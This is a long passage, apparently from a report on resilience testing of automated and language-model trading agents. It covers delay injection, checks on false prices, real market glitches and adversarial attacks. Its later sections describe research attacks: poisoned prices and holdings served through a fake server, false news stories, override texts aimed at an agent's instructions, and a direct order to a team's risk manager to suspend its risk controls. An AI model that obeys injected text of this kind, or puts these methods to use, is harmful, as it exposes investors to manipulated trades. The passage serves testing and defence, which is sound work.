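Sometimes the delay comes from a step outside the model's reasoning. The trading system in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) looks up similar past market situations before it decides. When it compared market indicators directly instead of searching text, each lookup took 0.006 seconds instead of about 3.1, and forecasts of price direction became 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate. Timing each step separately would show a tester where the delay could be reduced.

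### Four minutes per decision

TradingAgents is a popular open-source system in which language models act as a trading firm's analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers, and debate each trade. In their FARSIGHT study, Wang and Saxena timed five complete runs and found a median of more than 240 seconds per decision. They used the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning, so other settings should take longer. Five runs are enough to show that decisions take minutes, but not to estimate the slowest times reliably.

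A four-minute delay matters a great deal for a stop-loss, a rule to sell once the price has fallen to a set level, though it may not matter to an investor who buys shares to hold for a year. Suppose the agent should sell after a 3% fall, and the price starts dropping just after the agent has read the market. At the pace of the simulated crash, the price is down 3% after about 98 seconds. The agent finishes its first decision at 240 seconds, based on the price before the fall, and doesn't sell. It then reads the market again, with the price now down about 7.4%, and sends its sell order at 480 seconds. That is more than six minutes after the price had fallen 3%, and about three minutes after the lowest point of the crash.

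A stop-loss that depends on the model can therefore be almost two full decisions late. According to Wang and Saxena, the only stop-loss value in the TradingAgents code is a field that the model fills in in its report. A stop order held by the broker, or a fast path that works without the model, doesn't need to wait for that report. Speeding up the model may not be a good substitute, because a simulated crash got deeper when many agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240.

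### Injecting the delay

Linux's network emulator, netem, can delay packets by a fixed or random time. The tester can run it on a computer between the trading system and a venue simulator and set a different delay for each direction. To imitate a queue, the tester limits how much data the line can carry per second, so that surges in traffic cause the delay.

An emulator might not produce reordered messages on an order line, because most order lines use TCP, which restores the original sequence before the software reads the messages. One late packet holds up everything behind it, and a lost packet causes a delay while the sender transmits it again. Market data broadcasts don't have this protection, so random delay can reorder them.

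A proxy, a program that receives messages and passes them on, gives finer control because it can read them. It can delay confirmations while passing rejections on immediately, or delay cancellations while passing on new orders. For a language-model agent, testers can place a proxy in front of each tool and the model provider. They should first record the provider's response times for several weeks, including the busiest market hours, and then replay those delays at one, two and four times their original length. They should also measure the delay at the system itself, since the test equipment adds some of its own.

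### Finding the longest safe delay

A strategy usually becomes dangerous at a different delay from the one at which it stops making money. An agent whose orders always arrive after its competitors' may earn nothing and still keep its positions within limits. Tests for a safe delay should therefore measure things such as unintended exposure and orders sent on old data.

The tester starts with a run without added delay, then adds 10, 20, 50, 100 milliseconds and so on at one point in the system until it fails, and tries values between the last two to narrow down the limit. Each level needs enough runs to catch occasional failures. The tester also has to repeat the search on data from a volatile day and with every part slowed at once, because a surge in traffic rarely slows only one part.

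A shorter delay can do more harm than a longer one. Suppose the system stops trading when its data are more than two seconds old. It may pass the test with data 0.1 seconds late, fail at 1.9 seconds by buying at a stale price, and pass again at three seconds because it has stopped trading. A tester who tries only 0.1 and three seconds would miss the failure, so it makes sense to test delays just below and just above every time limit in the software.

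The price formula gives a rough check on the result. Suppose a firm accepts a loss of $1,000 on $1 million of shares it has not yet hedged. In a calm market, the typical price move reaches that amount after about 66 seconds. To withstand a move of three standard deviations at five times normal volatility, the firm has only 0.3 seconds to hedge. A fixed rule then has to send the hedge, because a model that takes four minutes to decide would be about 800 times too slow.

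## False prices, from data errors to deliberate manipulation

A false price can arrive on time, in the right order and with a correct timestamp. It may come from a typing error, a software bug at the exchange, or a person who wants the agent to make a bad trade. Counting messages and measuring their age won't reveal it, so the system has to check the price itself.

### Checks on incoming prices

The simplest check is a fixed range. For the example share, which trades at about $100, the system might reject any price below $50 or above $200. This catches a stored zero or a misplaced decimal point that turns $100 into $10, but not a false price of $95.

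A change limit is stricter. It rejects any price that differs by more than, say, 5% from a reference price calculated from recent prices. Suppose the reference is the average of the last five prices received, which were $100.00, $100.01, $100.02, $100.02 and a false $0.03. The average is $80.02, so the software would reject the next correct price as 25% too high. A single false price hardly affects the median, which is $100.01 in this example.

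A change limit can also reject correct prices. If the share really falls from $100 to $90 between two trades, the check rejects $90. If it keeps $100 as its reference, it also rejects every later price near $90, and the agent's price stays frozen for the rest of the day. A test should therefore include a large jump that doesn't reverse. It should also check what the system does after a rejection, when the safe choice is to treat the price as missing.

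The third check compares the price with a second source, which can't be a copy of the same feed. The example system can again use the futures price. If the share feed shows $95 while the futures still trade near $100, the share price is probably wrong. If both have dropped, the fall is probably real.

### Why a real crash looks like bad data

All three checks assume that large jumps are usually errors. On a calm day that is a good assumption. Suppose that in every 10 million price messages, five contain a large false jump and real jumps of that size occur 0.2 times on average. The probability that a given jump is false is:

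P(false) = false jumps / (false jumps + real jumps) = 5 / 5.2 = 96%

On a crash day, real jumps might occur ten times in 10 million messages, so the probability that a jump is false is 5/15, or 33%. A filter that discards every large jump is right 96% of the time on the calm day but wrong two-thirds of the time in the crash, when accurate prices matter most.

A second source improves these odds. Suppose it shows 95% of real jumps and repeats only 2% of the false ones.

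| Probability that the jump is false | Calm day | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking the second source | 96% | 33% |
| The second source doesn't show the jump | 99.8% | 91% |
| The second source also shows it | 34% | 1% |

Even a confirmed jump is false about a third of the time on the calm day, because real jumps are so rare. These figures assume that the two sources are independent. If both get their data from the same supplier and the second repeats half of all false jumps, the probability that a confirmed jump is false rises to 93% on the calm day and 21% in the crash.

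All these rates are invented, and an agent's owner has to estimate them for each kind of share. Some evidence comes from the change limit that US exchanges apply themselves, known as limit up-limit down. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the calculation:

price limits = reference price ± (reference price × permitted percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. For most of the day, large companies' shares can trade within 5% of the reference price and most others within 10%, with wider limits for shares priced at $3 or less. If the example share belongs to a large company, it can trade between $95 and $105. If the best bid reaches the upper limit or the best offer reaches the lower one, traders have 15 seconds to execute or cancel those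 orders. If they don't, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

In 2025, prices reached a limit 97,195 times, and 10,763 of these led to a trading pause, or about 43 per trading day. About 17% of the pauses came in the first 15 minutes after the opening. The average stock of a smaller company paused well over ten times as often as that of a large company. A filter with one setting for all stocks and all hours will therefore make many avoidable mistakes.

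An agent can use the published limits as an extra check, since no trade should occur outside them during regular hours. But the two data processors that produce the consolidated feeds also calculate these limits, and their output can be wrong too.

### The false price falls of 3 June 2024

This happened on the New York Stock Exchange in June 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which runs the consolidated feed for NYSE-listed shares, was changing the software that determines which opening prices the feed displays. The CTA said in a statement quoted by The Stack that the faulty price limits occurred between 9:30 and 10:27 am and may have been related to the new release. It ended the fault by switching to a backup data centre that was running a different version of the software; a backup running the same version might have repeated the error.

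NYSE said the limits had triggered halts in up to 40 symbols, while FTF News (2024) reported 49. The most extreme price change was in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, the most expensive shares on the US market. The times and prices below come mostly from *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, a letter to the SEC from Milan Galik, head of the broker Interactive Brokers (Galik, 2024).

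| Time | Berkshire A shares |
|---|---|
| About 9:50 am | The price drops from about $622,000 to $185 within seconds, and NYSE halts trading |
| Until 11:35 am | The consolidated feed still shows about $185 as the last trade |
| 11:35:54 am | Trading resumes at $648,000 |
| 98 seconds later | The price peaks at $741,971, then falls by more than $100,000 within seconds |
| Shortly before 4 pm | NYSE cancels the trades at about $185 |
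| Close | $631,110 |

Galik had a stake in the matter, because exchanges had refused his firm's request to cancel some of the expensive trades. His account of the false price matches Fortune's, which reports about a dozen trades at $185.10.

The cause of those trades is less clear. Markets Media (2024) reposted NYSE's notices with comments from traders, including Joe Saluzzi, who objected that wrong price limits could not explain how shares traded at such a price without first using up all the better bids in the order book. It matters for an agent that these were recorded trades, not a garbled number on one firm's network line, because any trader who took the data would have seen the price.

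A check that only requires a positive price would have accepted $185. A 5% or 10% change limit would have rejected it, and so would a comparison with Berkshire's cheaper Class B shares. Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* reports that the B shares were down 1.1% when the A shares showed a loss of 99.97%. An owner can exchange one A share for 1,500 B shares, so with B shares at $410, an A share is worth at least about $615,000. The comparison therefore works even if the agent has no earlier price for the A shares. According to AccessWDUN, the B shares seemed to trade more normally throughout the halt, so the comparison remained available.

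The reopening is a harder test. An agent that restarted during the halt might have loaded $185 as its reference price and then rejected the correct prices, which were about 3,500 times as high. An agent with the right reference and a 5% limit would have accepted the opening price of $648,000, which was only 4.2% above the last sensible price. The price then rose another 14.5% in many small steps, each close to the one before. The exchanges' own 10% limit didn't stop the rise either, because it was based on a five-minute average that included few trades and rose with the price.

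Galik proposes that after a system fault halts trading, the reference price should include the last orderly price before the halt, with a weight that shrinks to zero over five to ten minutes. An agent's owner can build the same rule. For example, if the last orderly price is $622,000, the recent average is $690,000 and each has half the weight, the reference price is $656,000. A 10% limit then blocks purchases above $721,600. In a real rally, the rule would keep the agent from buying for a few minutes, which usually does little harm.

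Many private investors saw the false price during the halt and sent market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. They expected to pay about $185 but paid $648,000 or more. Exchanges refused to cancel these trades because they fell within the published limits. An agent can make the same mistake if it treats the last trade as the price at which it can buy. An order with a maximum price of $630,000 would not have executed at the reopening.

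Cancelling the false trades caused a further problem. NYSE cancelled trades below a threshold that Fortune gives as $603,718.30, about 3% below the price before the fault. Suppose an agent had bought one share at $185.10 and sold it after the reopening for $700,000. NYSE would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale. The agent would then have been short one share worth over $600,000, with only minutes to buy it back before the close.

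A test based on that day would show the agent a dozen trades at a 99.97% discount, then halt trading for an hour and three-quarters while still displaying the false price. It would restart the agent during the halt, resume trading 4% higher, raise the price in small steps, and later cancel any purchase made at the false price. To pass, the agent must send no order based on the $185 price, and its record of holdings must be correct after the cancellation.

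### The negative oil price of April 2020

On 20 April 2020, the main US oil futures contract, due to expire the next day, settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The price looked impossible but was real, because holders who couldn't take delivery of oil were paying others to take the contract from them. *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, describes how the firm handled that price. Interactive Brokers settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

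CME had issued notices on 3, 8 and 15 April about possible negative prices, and the last one offered firms a system for testing them. Interactive Brokers had started changing and testing its software but had not yet switched its oil contracts to the new rules. The program that distributes market data inside the firm therefore rejected the negative prices as errors.

That rejection affected several other functions. Customers' screens didn't show the negative price. Customers couldn't enter orders with a negative price limit, or sell their contracts once the price was below zero. In some cases they could still buy, and a few purchases went through at negative prices. The program that valued accounts never received the new price, so it overstated the value of accounts that held the contracts and didn't start the automatic sales that would normally have limited their losses.

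The firm later found a second fault, in its calculation of initial margin, the money a customer must have available to open a position. For one of the contracts, the software used whichever was lower:

margin required = the smaller of $8,462.50 and the contract's value

This contract covers 1,000 barrels, so at $2.50 a barrel it was worth $2,500. A customer with $8,462.50 could then buy three contracts instead of one. The closer the price came to zero, the more contracts the software let customers buy, and each one could lose another $37,630 after the price fell below zero. Nobody would find this error by testing with prices in their usual range, because the contract is then always worth more than $8,462.50.

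Interactive Brokers paid 272 customers more than $82.57 million in compensation, and the CFTC imposed a $1.75 million penalty. Prices had been negative for only 22 minutes before the contract settled.

No fixed range of acceptable prices could have classified both the Berkshire and oil prices correctly, since $185 is an ordinary share price and minus $37.63 is not an ordinary price for anything. Percentage changes are also misleading near zero. A change from 10 cents to minus 10 cents is a fall of 200%, and many trained models use the logarithm of the ratio of two prices, which is not a real number if exactly one of them is negative. Information other than the price itself settled each case: the B shares for Berkshire, and the exchange's notices for oil. Someone at the firm has to read such notices and update the checks.

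A safer filter has a third category, for prices that are suspicious but unconfirmed. While a price is in this category, the agent opens no new positions, and a person gets an alert. Whether to allow automatic sales is harder to decide. If the software values Berkshire at $185 and immediately sells a customer's other shares to cover the apparent loss, it turns a display error into a real loss. If it ignores the oil price, which was real, the customer's loss grows. It makes sense to require confirmation from a second source before forced sales.

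Testers can run both cases through every program that uses prices, including the ones for risk limits and account values. They should also test a price of zero, which some software uses to mean "no price".

### Manipulation within the normal range

A manipulator can mislead an agent without producing an unusual price. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they execute, to give a false impression of supply or demand. It has been illegal in the US since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The order book is still accurate in a narrow sense, because the orders exist and anyone could trade with them until they are cancelled, so the data passes range checks, change limits and comparisons between feeds.

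In the earlier example, buyers want 400 shares and sellers offer 200, which gives an order imbalance of +0.33. If another 600 shares appear on the sell side, the imbalance becomes (400 − 800)/1,200, or −0.33, although no shares have traded. An agent that relies on this number changes its forecast from a rise to a fall.

Trained models have a less obvious weakness, because they combine so many inputs. Take a simple model that multiplies 6,000 recent values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an error shifts each input by 0.02. If the errors are random, most of them cancel out:

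typical change in score = √6,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.015

If someone chooses the direction of each error to match the sign of its weight, they all add up:

largest change in score = 6,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.2

The chosen errors are no bigger than the random ones, but their effect is about 77 times as large. In the probability formula given earlier, a change of 1.2 in one outcome's score multiplies its odds by 3.3. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. They first studied such inputs mostly in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify an object.

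### An attack through the order book

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues looked for such changes in order books. They trained models to predict whether the price of Ford, General Electric or Nvidia shares would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The data came from the first hour of trading on Nasdaq in September and October 2019.

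The models didn't see the order book itself. They read one number for each hundredth of a second over the last minute, 6,000 in all. This number, the size-weighted average, combines the ten best prices on each side of the book:

size-weighted average = sum of (price × shares at that price) / total number of shares

If an order book has only one price on each side, with 400 shares bid at $99.99 and 200 offered at $100.01, the average price weighted by size is $99.997. If someone offers another 200 shares at $100.01, the average rises to $100.00. The best prices haven't changed and nobody has traded, but the price fed to the model has risen slightly.

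The simulated attacker could only add whole numbers of shares at existing prices. Goldblum and colleagues wrote a program that kept each added order in all later snapshots until a trade took place at its price, then counted the order as executed. The program also let them calculate how each added share would affect the forecast. It had the same weakness as a replay, because it included no other traders who could react to the orders.

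The researchers measured the size of an attack in three ways. Its cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares during the minute, excluding fees. The capital required is the total value of all the orders placed. The relative size is the number of added shares as a percentage of those in the book. The average cost was under $1, because few of the orders executed and prices rose about as often as they fell. Cost was therefore useless as a limit, and they capped the capital at $100,000 instead.

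They compared the attack with orders placed at random. The results below are for an ordinary neural network with four hidden layers.

| | Ford | General Electric | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts, original data | 36.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| With random orders worth over $2 million | 33.1% | 33.7% | 34.4% |
| With chosen orders | 7.2% | 9.9% | 27.6% |
| Average capital for chosen orders | $24,055 | $23,853 | $49,556 |
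| Relative size of chosen orders | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Nvidia was harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so adding even one share changed the average by a fairly large amount.

These attacks could not happen in practice because they required the attacker to know the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data in advance. Goldblum and colleagues also built fixed sequences of orders from past data and applied them to new data and to models the attacker had not seen. For Ford stock, a sequence built on one network fooled that network 36% of the time and a different type of network, an LSTM, 40% of the time. These rates count only forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the attacker's target. The added orders made up about 0.8% of the order book.

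The LSTM result matters to testers because a model that survives one kind of search may fail under another. In the first experiment, the LSTM had looked safer than the other network on Ford and General Electric, but Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its structure merely hid the information their search method needed.

The practical danger is hard to judge from this study. The models scored between 34% and 37% across all stocks and types, while guessing would have scored 33%. Forecasts this uncertain are easy to flip. Goldblum and colleagues argue that weak forecasts are normal in this field, since profitable models often beat guessing by only a few percentage points. But they tested only forecasts, not trades. An agent that acts only on strong forecasts might have ignored many of the altered ones.

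### An attack on the data stream

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, assumed a more powerful attacker, who can alter prices on their way to the agent. This could be a hacker on the connection, a dishonest broker, or a hacker who controls a broker's systems. The attacker doesn't place any orders, so the real market is unaffected.

The targets were three types of neural network that read 25 minutes of share prices and predicted whether the price would rise or fall in the next five. They were right 66% to 68% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for guessing. That is unusually high for such forecasts, which is a reason to doubt that the setting closely resembles live trading.

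Nehemya and colleagues designed an attack to make the models always predict a rise. For each stock and model, they used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 to calculate one fixed pattern of small price changes, which they then added to data from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or two cents on a $100 share.

With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average, compared with a baseline of roughly half, because half of the test samples were real rises. The pattern worked worst in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply and the data no longer resembled the data used to build it.

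Random changes of the same size barely affected the overall share of "rise" forecasts, but they flipped 16% to 18% of individual forecasts, in no consistent direction. The chosen pattern flipped about 40%. The result for random changes may be more useful for an ordinary resilience test, because it means an accidental two-cent error could change about one forecast in six.

A pattern built for one network also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% for IBM and Apple shares. The three networks shared training data and code for preparing inputs, which Nehemya and colleagues consider the likely reason. The result therefore provides little evidence about attacks on a firm's private model, and is more relevant to people who all download the same open-source trading program.

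The defences did poorly, even though the researchers supplied the exact pattern and the share of the data that was altered. One detector failed to find the altered prices. Another found more of them but raised too many false alarms, and both got worse from week to week.

Adversarial training adds altered examples, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. When altered examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate dropped from over 90% to about 70%, and the model's accuracy on normal data dropped from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Measured from the 50% that guessing would give, retraining removed about half of the attack's effect and about half of the model's forecasting ability. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for trading. That conclusion is broader than their results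 support, because they tested only one simple form of retraining on one set of models.

They also suggest buying data from several brokers and discarding prices that don't match. But a two-cent difference is normal. The price of the example share typically moves that far within three seconds, so two honest brokers whose data are a few seconds apart will often differ by that much. Comparing many prices helps if the errors are consistently in one direction. If random differences are typically two cents, the average of 100 independent comparisons is accurate to about 0.2 cents, which is enough to reveal a steady two-cent bias, but the agent may already have traded before making that many comparisons.

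Encryption and digital signatures protect prices from tampering on the way from broker to customer, but they do not stop the broker from sending false prices. Large firms usually take data directly from exchanges, so this attack is more plausible against a private investor whose agent gets its prices and places its orders through a single broker.

Both studies are five years old, and in both the researchers attacked small networks they had trained for the purpose, so the success rates are not estimates for the trading systems of 2026. The findings also differ on which shares are at risk. Nehemya and colleagues expect attacks through the order book to work only on rarely traded shares, because a busy book changes before the attacker's orders arrive. Goldblum and colleagues had the least success with the stock that traded least, but their simulation did not include any delay.

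For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the damage can last longer than the false data, because the agent's position is one of its inputs. If a false price makes it buy 1,000 shares, those shares affect its next decisions even after prices return to normal. The tester should continue the run for some time after the last false price and compare the agent's position with its position in the clean run.

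### Price sources for crypto contracts

Some crypto platforms lend money through smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. A smart contract can't look up market prices by itself, so a service called an oracle supplies them. If the oracle takes its price from a market with little trading, a wealthy trader can move that price with real purchases.

Suppose a contract lends up to half the value of the tokens a customer deposits. A customer who deposits one million tokens at $1 each can borrow $500,000. If the reported price rises to $10 for a few minutes, the customer can borrow $5 million. If they do, then once the price returns to $1 the contract holds tokens worth $1 million against a $5 million loan, and the customer has no financial reason to repay it.

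The crypto platform Mango Markets lost over $110 million in a similar way in October 2022. In January 2023 the CFTC accused the trader Avraham Eisenberg of building a large position linked to Mango's own token, then buying the token on the exchanges that supplied the platform's price. The price rose more than tenfold, and he borrowed other customers' assets against the apparent gain. Mango's software worked as designed and calculated the loan from the price it received. Eisenberg said publicly that his trades were legal. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but the trial judge overturned the verdict in 2025, partly because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong district.

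A common defence is to average the price over a longer period. If the token trades at $10 for three minutes and at $1 for the other 27, its 30-minute average is $1.90. Averaging also delays the response to a real crash. Three minutes after the price falls from $1 to 50 cents, the average is still 95 cents, and the contract keeps lending almost as much as before. Testers should run both cases on a private copy of the contract, and also test a limit on the total amount it can lend against any one token.

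### Searching for a model's worst case

Goldblum and colleagues also propose using their attack to test a model's reliability before it goes live or after an incident. The tester acts as the attacker and searches for the smallest change in the data that causes a serious mistake. Random errors are a poor substitute for this search, as the results for Ford show. A model could pass 300 runs with random errors and still have a severe weakness that a deliberate search would find quickly.

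The search should be limited to changes that a real fault could produce. Otherwise, it will only show that unrealistic data lead to bad trades. For data from a single broker, the limit might be two cents on any price. For an order book, it might be extra orders equal to 1% of the shares on display.

It also needs a definition of harm. A flipped forecast matters only if it leads to a trade, so the tester should search for the largest unintended position and run the whole system, including its hard limits. For the example system, the results might look like this:

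| Largest change allowed in any price | Largest unintended position, random errors | Largest unintended position, chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 0 shares | 0 shares |
| 1 cent | 0 shares | 1,000 shares |
| 2 cents | 1,000 shares | 5,000 shares, where the hard limit stops the agent |

From these invented figures, the owner would learn that the model is safe only against errors of less than a cent and that the hard limit prevents worse outcomes. If ordinary differences between data suppliers reach two cents, the model needs work even without an attack.

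If the tester has the model's code, the search can calculate which inputs affect the decision most. For a model on an outside company's servers, the search has to try many variations and keep the most harmful ones, which takes longer and finds less. The LSTM result is a reason to use at least two search methods. The worst damage they find is only a lower bound on the possible damage.

The search can show that a certain pattern of two-cent errors makes the agent buy 5,000 shares, but it can't show how often that pattern will occur, if ever. The owner still has to weigh the possible loss against the cost of a fix. Requiring a forecast to win by a wider margin before the agent trades is often cheaper than retraining, but it also prevents some good trades.

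All of this testing should be done in a simulator, because placing the orders at a real venue to see how an agent reacts would be spoofing, even if the agent belonged to the tester. The firm should add any harmful case the search finds to the tests it repeats after each change to the model. It should also run a new search each time, because retraining may fix the old weakness but introduce another.

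## How language-model trading agents respond to faulty inputs

A language-model agent reads prices, news, its own trading record and its instructions as text, so an error in any of them can change its next order. Most experiments on such errors come from security research and imitate an attacker. They are still useful for resilience testing, because an agent that reads a wrong number usually can't tell whether a hacker or a software bug produced it. But an attacker picks the most harmful error available, so the attacks' success rates probably overstate the danger of accidental errors.

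In TradeTrap, Yan and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, using the October 2025 replay described earlier. They call the replay closed-loop because each trade changes the agent's cash and holdings, but its orders never affect market prices.

### Three days of false prices

In one test, a fake server stood between an adaptive agent and its sources of prices and social-media posts. The server worked normally until 22 October, then began sending invented data. The agent's tool for placing trades kept working.

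| Date | Prices shown | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Microsoft $200, Apple $100 (falls of about 60%) | Bought five Microsoft and nine Apple shares for $1,900 |
| 23 October | Microsoft $520.54, Apple $258.45 | Sold everything and recorded $5,667.75 in cash |
| 24 October | Almost unchanged | Recorded nine Apple shares and $3,352.95 in cash, and did nothing |

The agent treated the crash as a chance to buy at a discount. According to its log, it spent 72% of its $2,639 in cash, although a summary table in the paper gives 78%. It also sought to buy 31 Nvidia shares but couldn't afford them. A limit that rejected price changes above 5% would have blocked both false prices. Checking the prices against the social-media posts would not have helped, because the posts came through the same fake server.

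The profit was false because the agent's purchases were recorded at the false prices of $200 and $100. At the next day's prices, the same shares would have cost $4,929, almost twice the agent's cash. A more realistic test would show the agent the false price but execute its orders at the real one.

On the third day, the agent's record again included the Apple shares it had sold. The total value in the record was $5,689, only about $21 more than the cash the agent had recorded the day before. A check on the account's total value would therefore have missed the error, but comparing the record with the broker's list of shares would have caught it.

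Yan and colleagues blame the model for losing track of its holdings after the rapid price changes. But the log's description of that day's input includes a reconciliation that showed the agent still had part of its holdings. The wrong record may therefore have come from outside the model, in which case a better model would not fix it. This single case shows that such an error can happen, but not how often.

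### False positions and misleading returns

The most harmful faults concerned the agent's own holdings. In one test, Yan and colleagues added invented trades to the file the agent reads to find its positions. The adaptive agent's return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's from 0.99% to −0.17%.

In another test, the agent saw altered holdings before each decision, while a correct record was kept elsewhere. The adaptive agent was always shown a holding of zero shares in one company, so it kept buying the stock. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%, and its largest position grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio.

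The market rose that month, so the unintended purchases made money, and a tester who looked only at the return would conclude that the fault had improved the agent. But if the largest position had fallen by 20%, the account would have lost 12.6% at the larger size, compared with 7.8% at the smaller one.

The procedural agent's record always showed shares that it no longer owned, so it kept selling them. The simulator allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 account owns ten shares at $100 and sells ten every session because its record still shows ten. After 21 sessions it is short 200 shares worth $20,000, and a 10% price rise costs it $2,000.

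The procedural agent lost about 61% of its capital in much the same way. On average, its positions were worth almost 6.5 times its capital. The simulator apparently didn't limit borrowing, but brokers normally do, so a real account would probably have hit a limit before losing this much.

Adjusting the return for risk doesn't solve the measurement problem. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by how much returns typically vary, and investors often regard a value above 1 as good. The agent that lost 61% had a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, which is possible because the ratio uses a simple average of returns. An account that loses 80% one day and gains 200% the next has an average daily return of 60%, even though $100 in it has shrunk to $60.

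The position gap, which is the difference between recorded and actual holdings, gives a clearer result. It grew with each unnecessary trade by either agent, whichever way the market moved, so a tester could have failed both agents after the first few trades without waiting to see which made money.

### Comparing adaptive and procedural agents

The table shows results from the clean run first, then the fault run. "Largest position" means the highest share of the portfolio that any single position reached during the month.

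| Fault | Adaptive agent's return | Adaptive agent's largest position | Procedural agent's return | Procedural agent's largest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59% → 5.26% | 80% → 77% | no clean run → 5.83% | no clean run → 19% |
| Reversed instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 39% → 100% | 0.91% → 0.57% | 19% → 16% |
| Invented trades in the record | 7.81% → 1.88% | 39% → 43% | 0.99% → −0.17% | 16% → 15% |
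| False current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 39% → 63% | 0.91% → −61.02% | 19% → 100% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that adaptive agents are more vulnerable to false information and procedural agents to false records. A plausible explanation is that an adaptive agent can act on any story it reads, while a procedural agent follows fixed steps, which limits its reaction, but relies on whatever holdings data it receives. With reversed instructions, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47, while the procedural agent traded about as often as before.

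The numbers support this conclusion only weakly, because the two agents received opposite errors in the last test. The adaptive agent's error made it buy, and it could buy only as much as its cash allowed. The procedural agent's error made it sell short, and nothing limited how much it could sell. A fair comparison would test each agent with both errors.

The false-news test has no matching clean run for the procedural agent. Yan and colleagues describe the agent's 5.83% return with false news as close to the clean baseline, but their clean runs of that agent returned 0.91% and 0.99%. The false-news run may have used different settings, or the false news may have helped by chance.

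The procedural agent also had less money at stake. In the clean runs, it invested about 21% of its capital on average, compared with 75% for the adaptive agent, so an equally bad choice of shares would cost it roughly a quarter as much. A limit on total investment could give an adaptive agent the same protection.

Yan and colleagues don't report repeating any run, and they don't name the language model behind the agents. With reversed instructions, the procedural agent earned 0.34 percentage points less, or $17 on its starting capital of $5,000, which could easily be due to chance. The 61% loss is more convincing because it is large and has a clear cause.

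TradeTrap's experiments also don't test delayed messages or failed orders, two of the faults that matter most in an outage. The paper does list delay and misuse of tools among the weaknesses of order execution.

### One false news story

Even real news increased the adaptive agent's risk. Adding it raised the return from 7.81% to 11.59%, but the largest position grew from 39% to 80% of the portfolio. When Yan and colleagues replaced the real stories with false ones, the return fell to 5.26%, but the positions stayed almost as large.

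Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured how often a single false news item changes a trading agent's decision. Their agent sends one request to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, with price indicators, the current position and a block of news. They added short false texts to the news for 15 US stocks and counted a success whenever the agent changed its action or its number of shares. They repeated the run without false texts 150 times and got the same decisions every time, so few, if any, of the changes were due to chance.

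Invented news changed 62% of decisions, compared with 14% for texts written to override the agent's instructions or rules. Two texts of about 30 words each changed the agent's decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One reported that a chief executive had been arrested, and the other that a finance chief had resigned after admitting that revenue was inflated.

Some reaction is reasonable, since the agent had no tool for checking the story and a real arrest would be a good reason to sell. The agent's sensitivity to wording is more worrying. Removing a named source or an urgent tag such as "BREAKING" could cut a text's success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Testers should try several wordings of each false story.

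The effect also depended on what the agent was already going to do. A false panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to do nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. When the agent already owned the stock, the attacks changed no decisions because it was already going to sell. A tester who started every run with the agent owning shares would have concluded that the agent was immune to the attacks.

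Larger models handled some faults better. GPT-4o resisted the false indicators completely, but invented facts still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. Wang and Saxena's FARSIGHT found that three newer models, in use in 2026, sold a whole position after one fake headline.

Attack success rates are lower in other setups. Wang and Saxena cite a 26.67% success rate on Bitcoin data for AutoRedTrader, an attack that rewrites false stories after feedback from the target agent. The rates aren't directly comparable because the agents, assets and attacks differ.

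### Agents that work in teams

Some systems divide the work among several language-model agents, which gives more chances to catch an error but also more places for one to enter. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents acting as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager on four US shares and Bitcoin. The test used 61 trading days from early 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the prices.

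Each attack was meant to produce a particular decision, either to buy or to sell. The percentages below exclude days on which the team would have made that decision anyway.

| What the researchers altered | Success when aiming for a sale | Success when aiming for a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten news articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| One in ten social-media posts, with added instructions | 29.8% | 24.0% |
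| One researcher's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| The trader's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| The risk manager's input | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager made the final decision, so no other agent could correct it. The attack on the risk manager also used a direct order to suspend the risk controls, so that attack is hard to compare with a few false articles.

The faults again rank differently by financial result. On a $100,000 account, the attack on the risk manager lost an average of $43 per attempt, and the median successful attempt lost nothing. The account could not sell short, so a sell order had no effect if it owned no shares. Reversing the trader's decisions made an average profit of $40. The number of changed decisions would overstate the cost of the risk-manager attack in this test, but profit alone would make the reversal look harmless.

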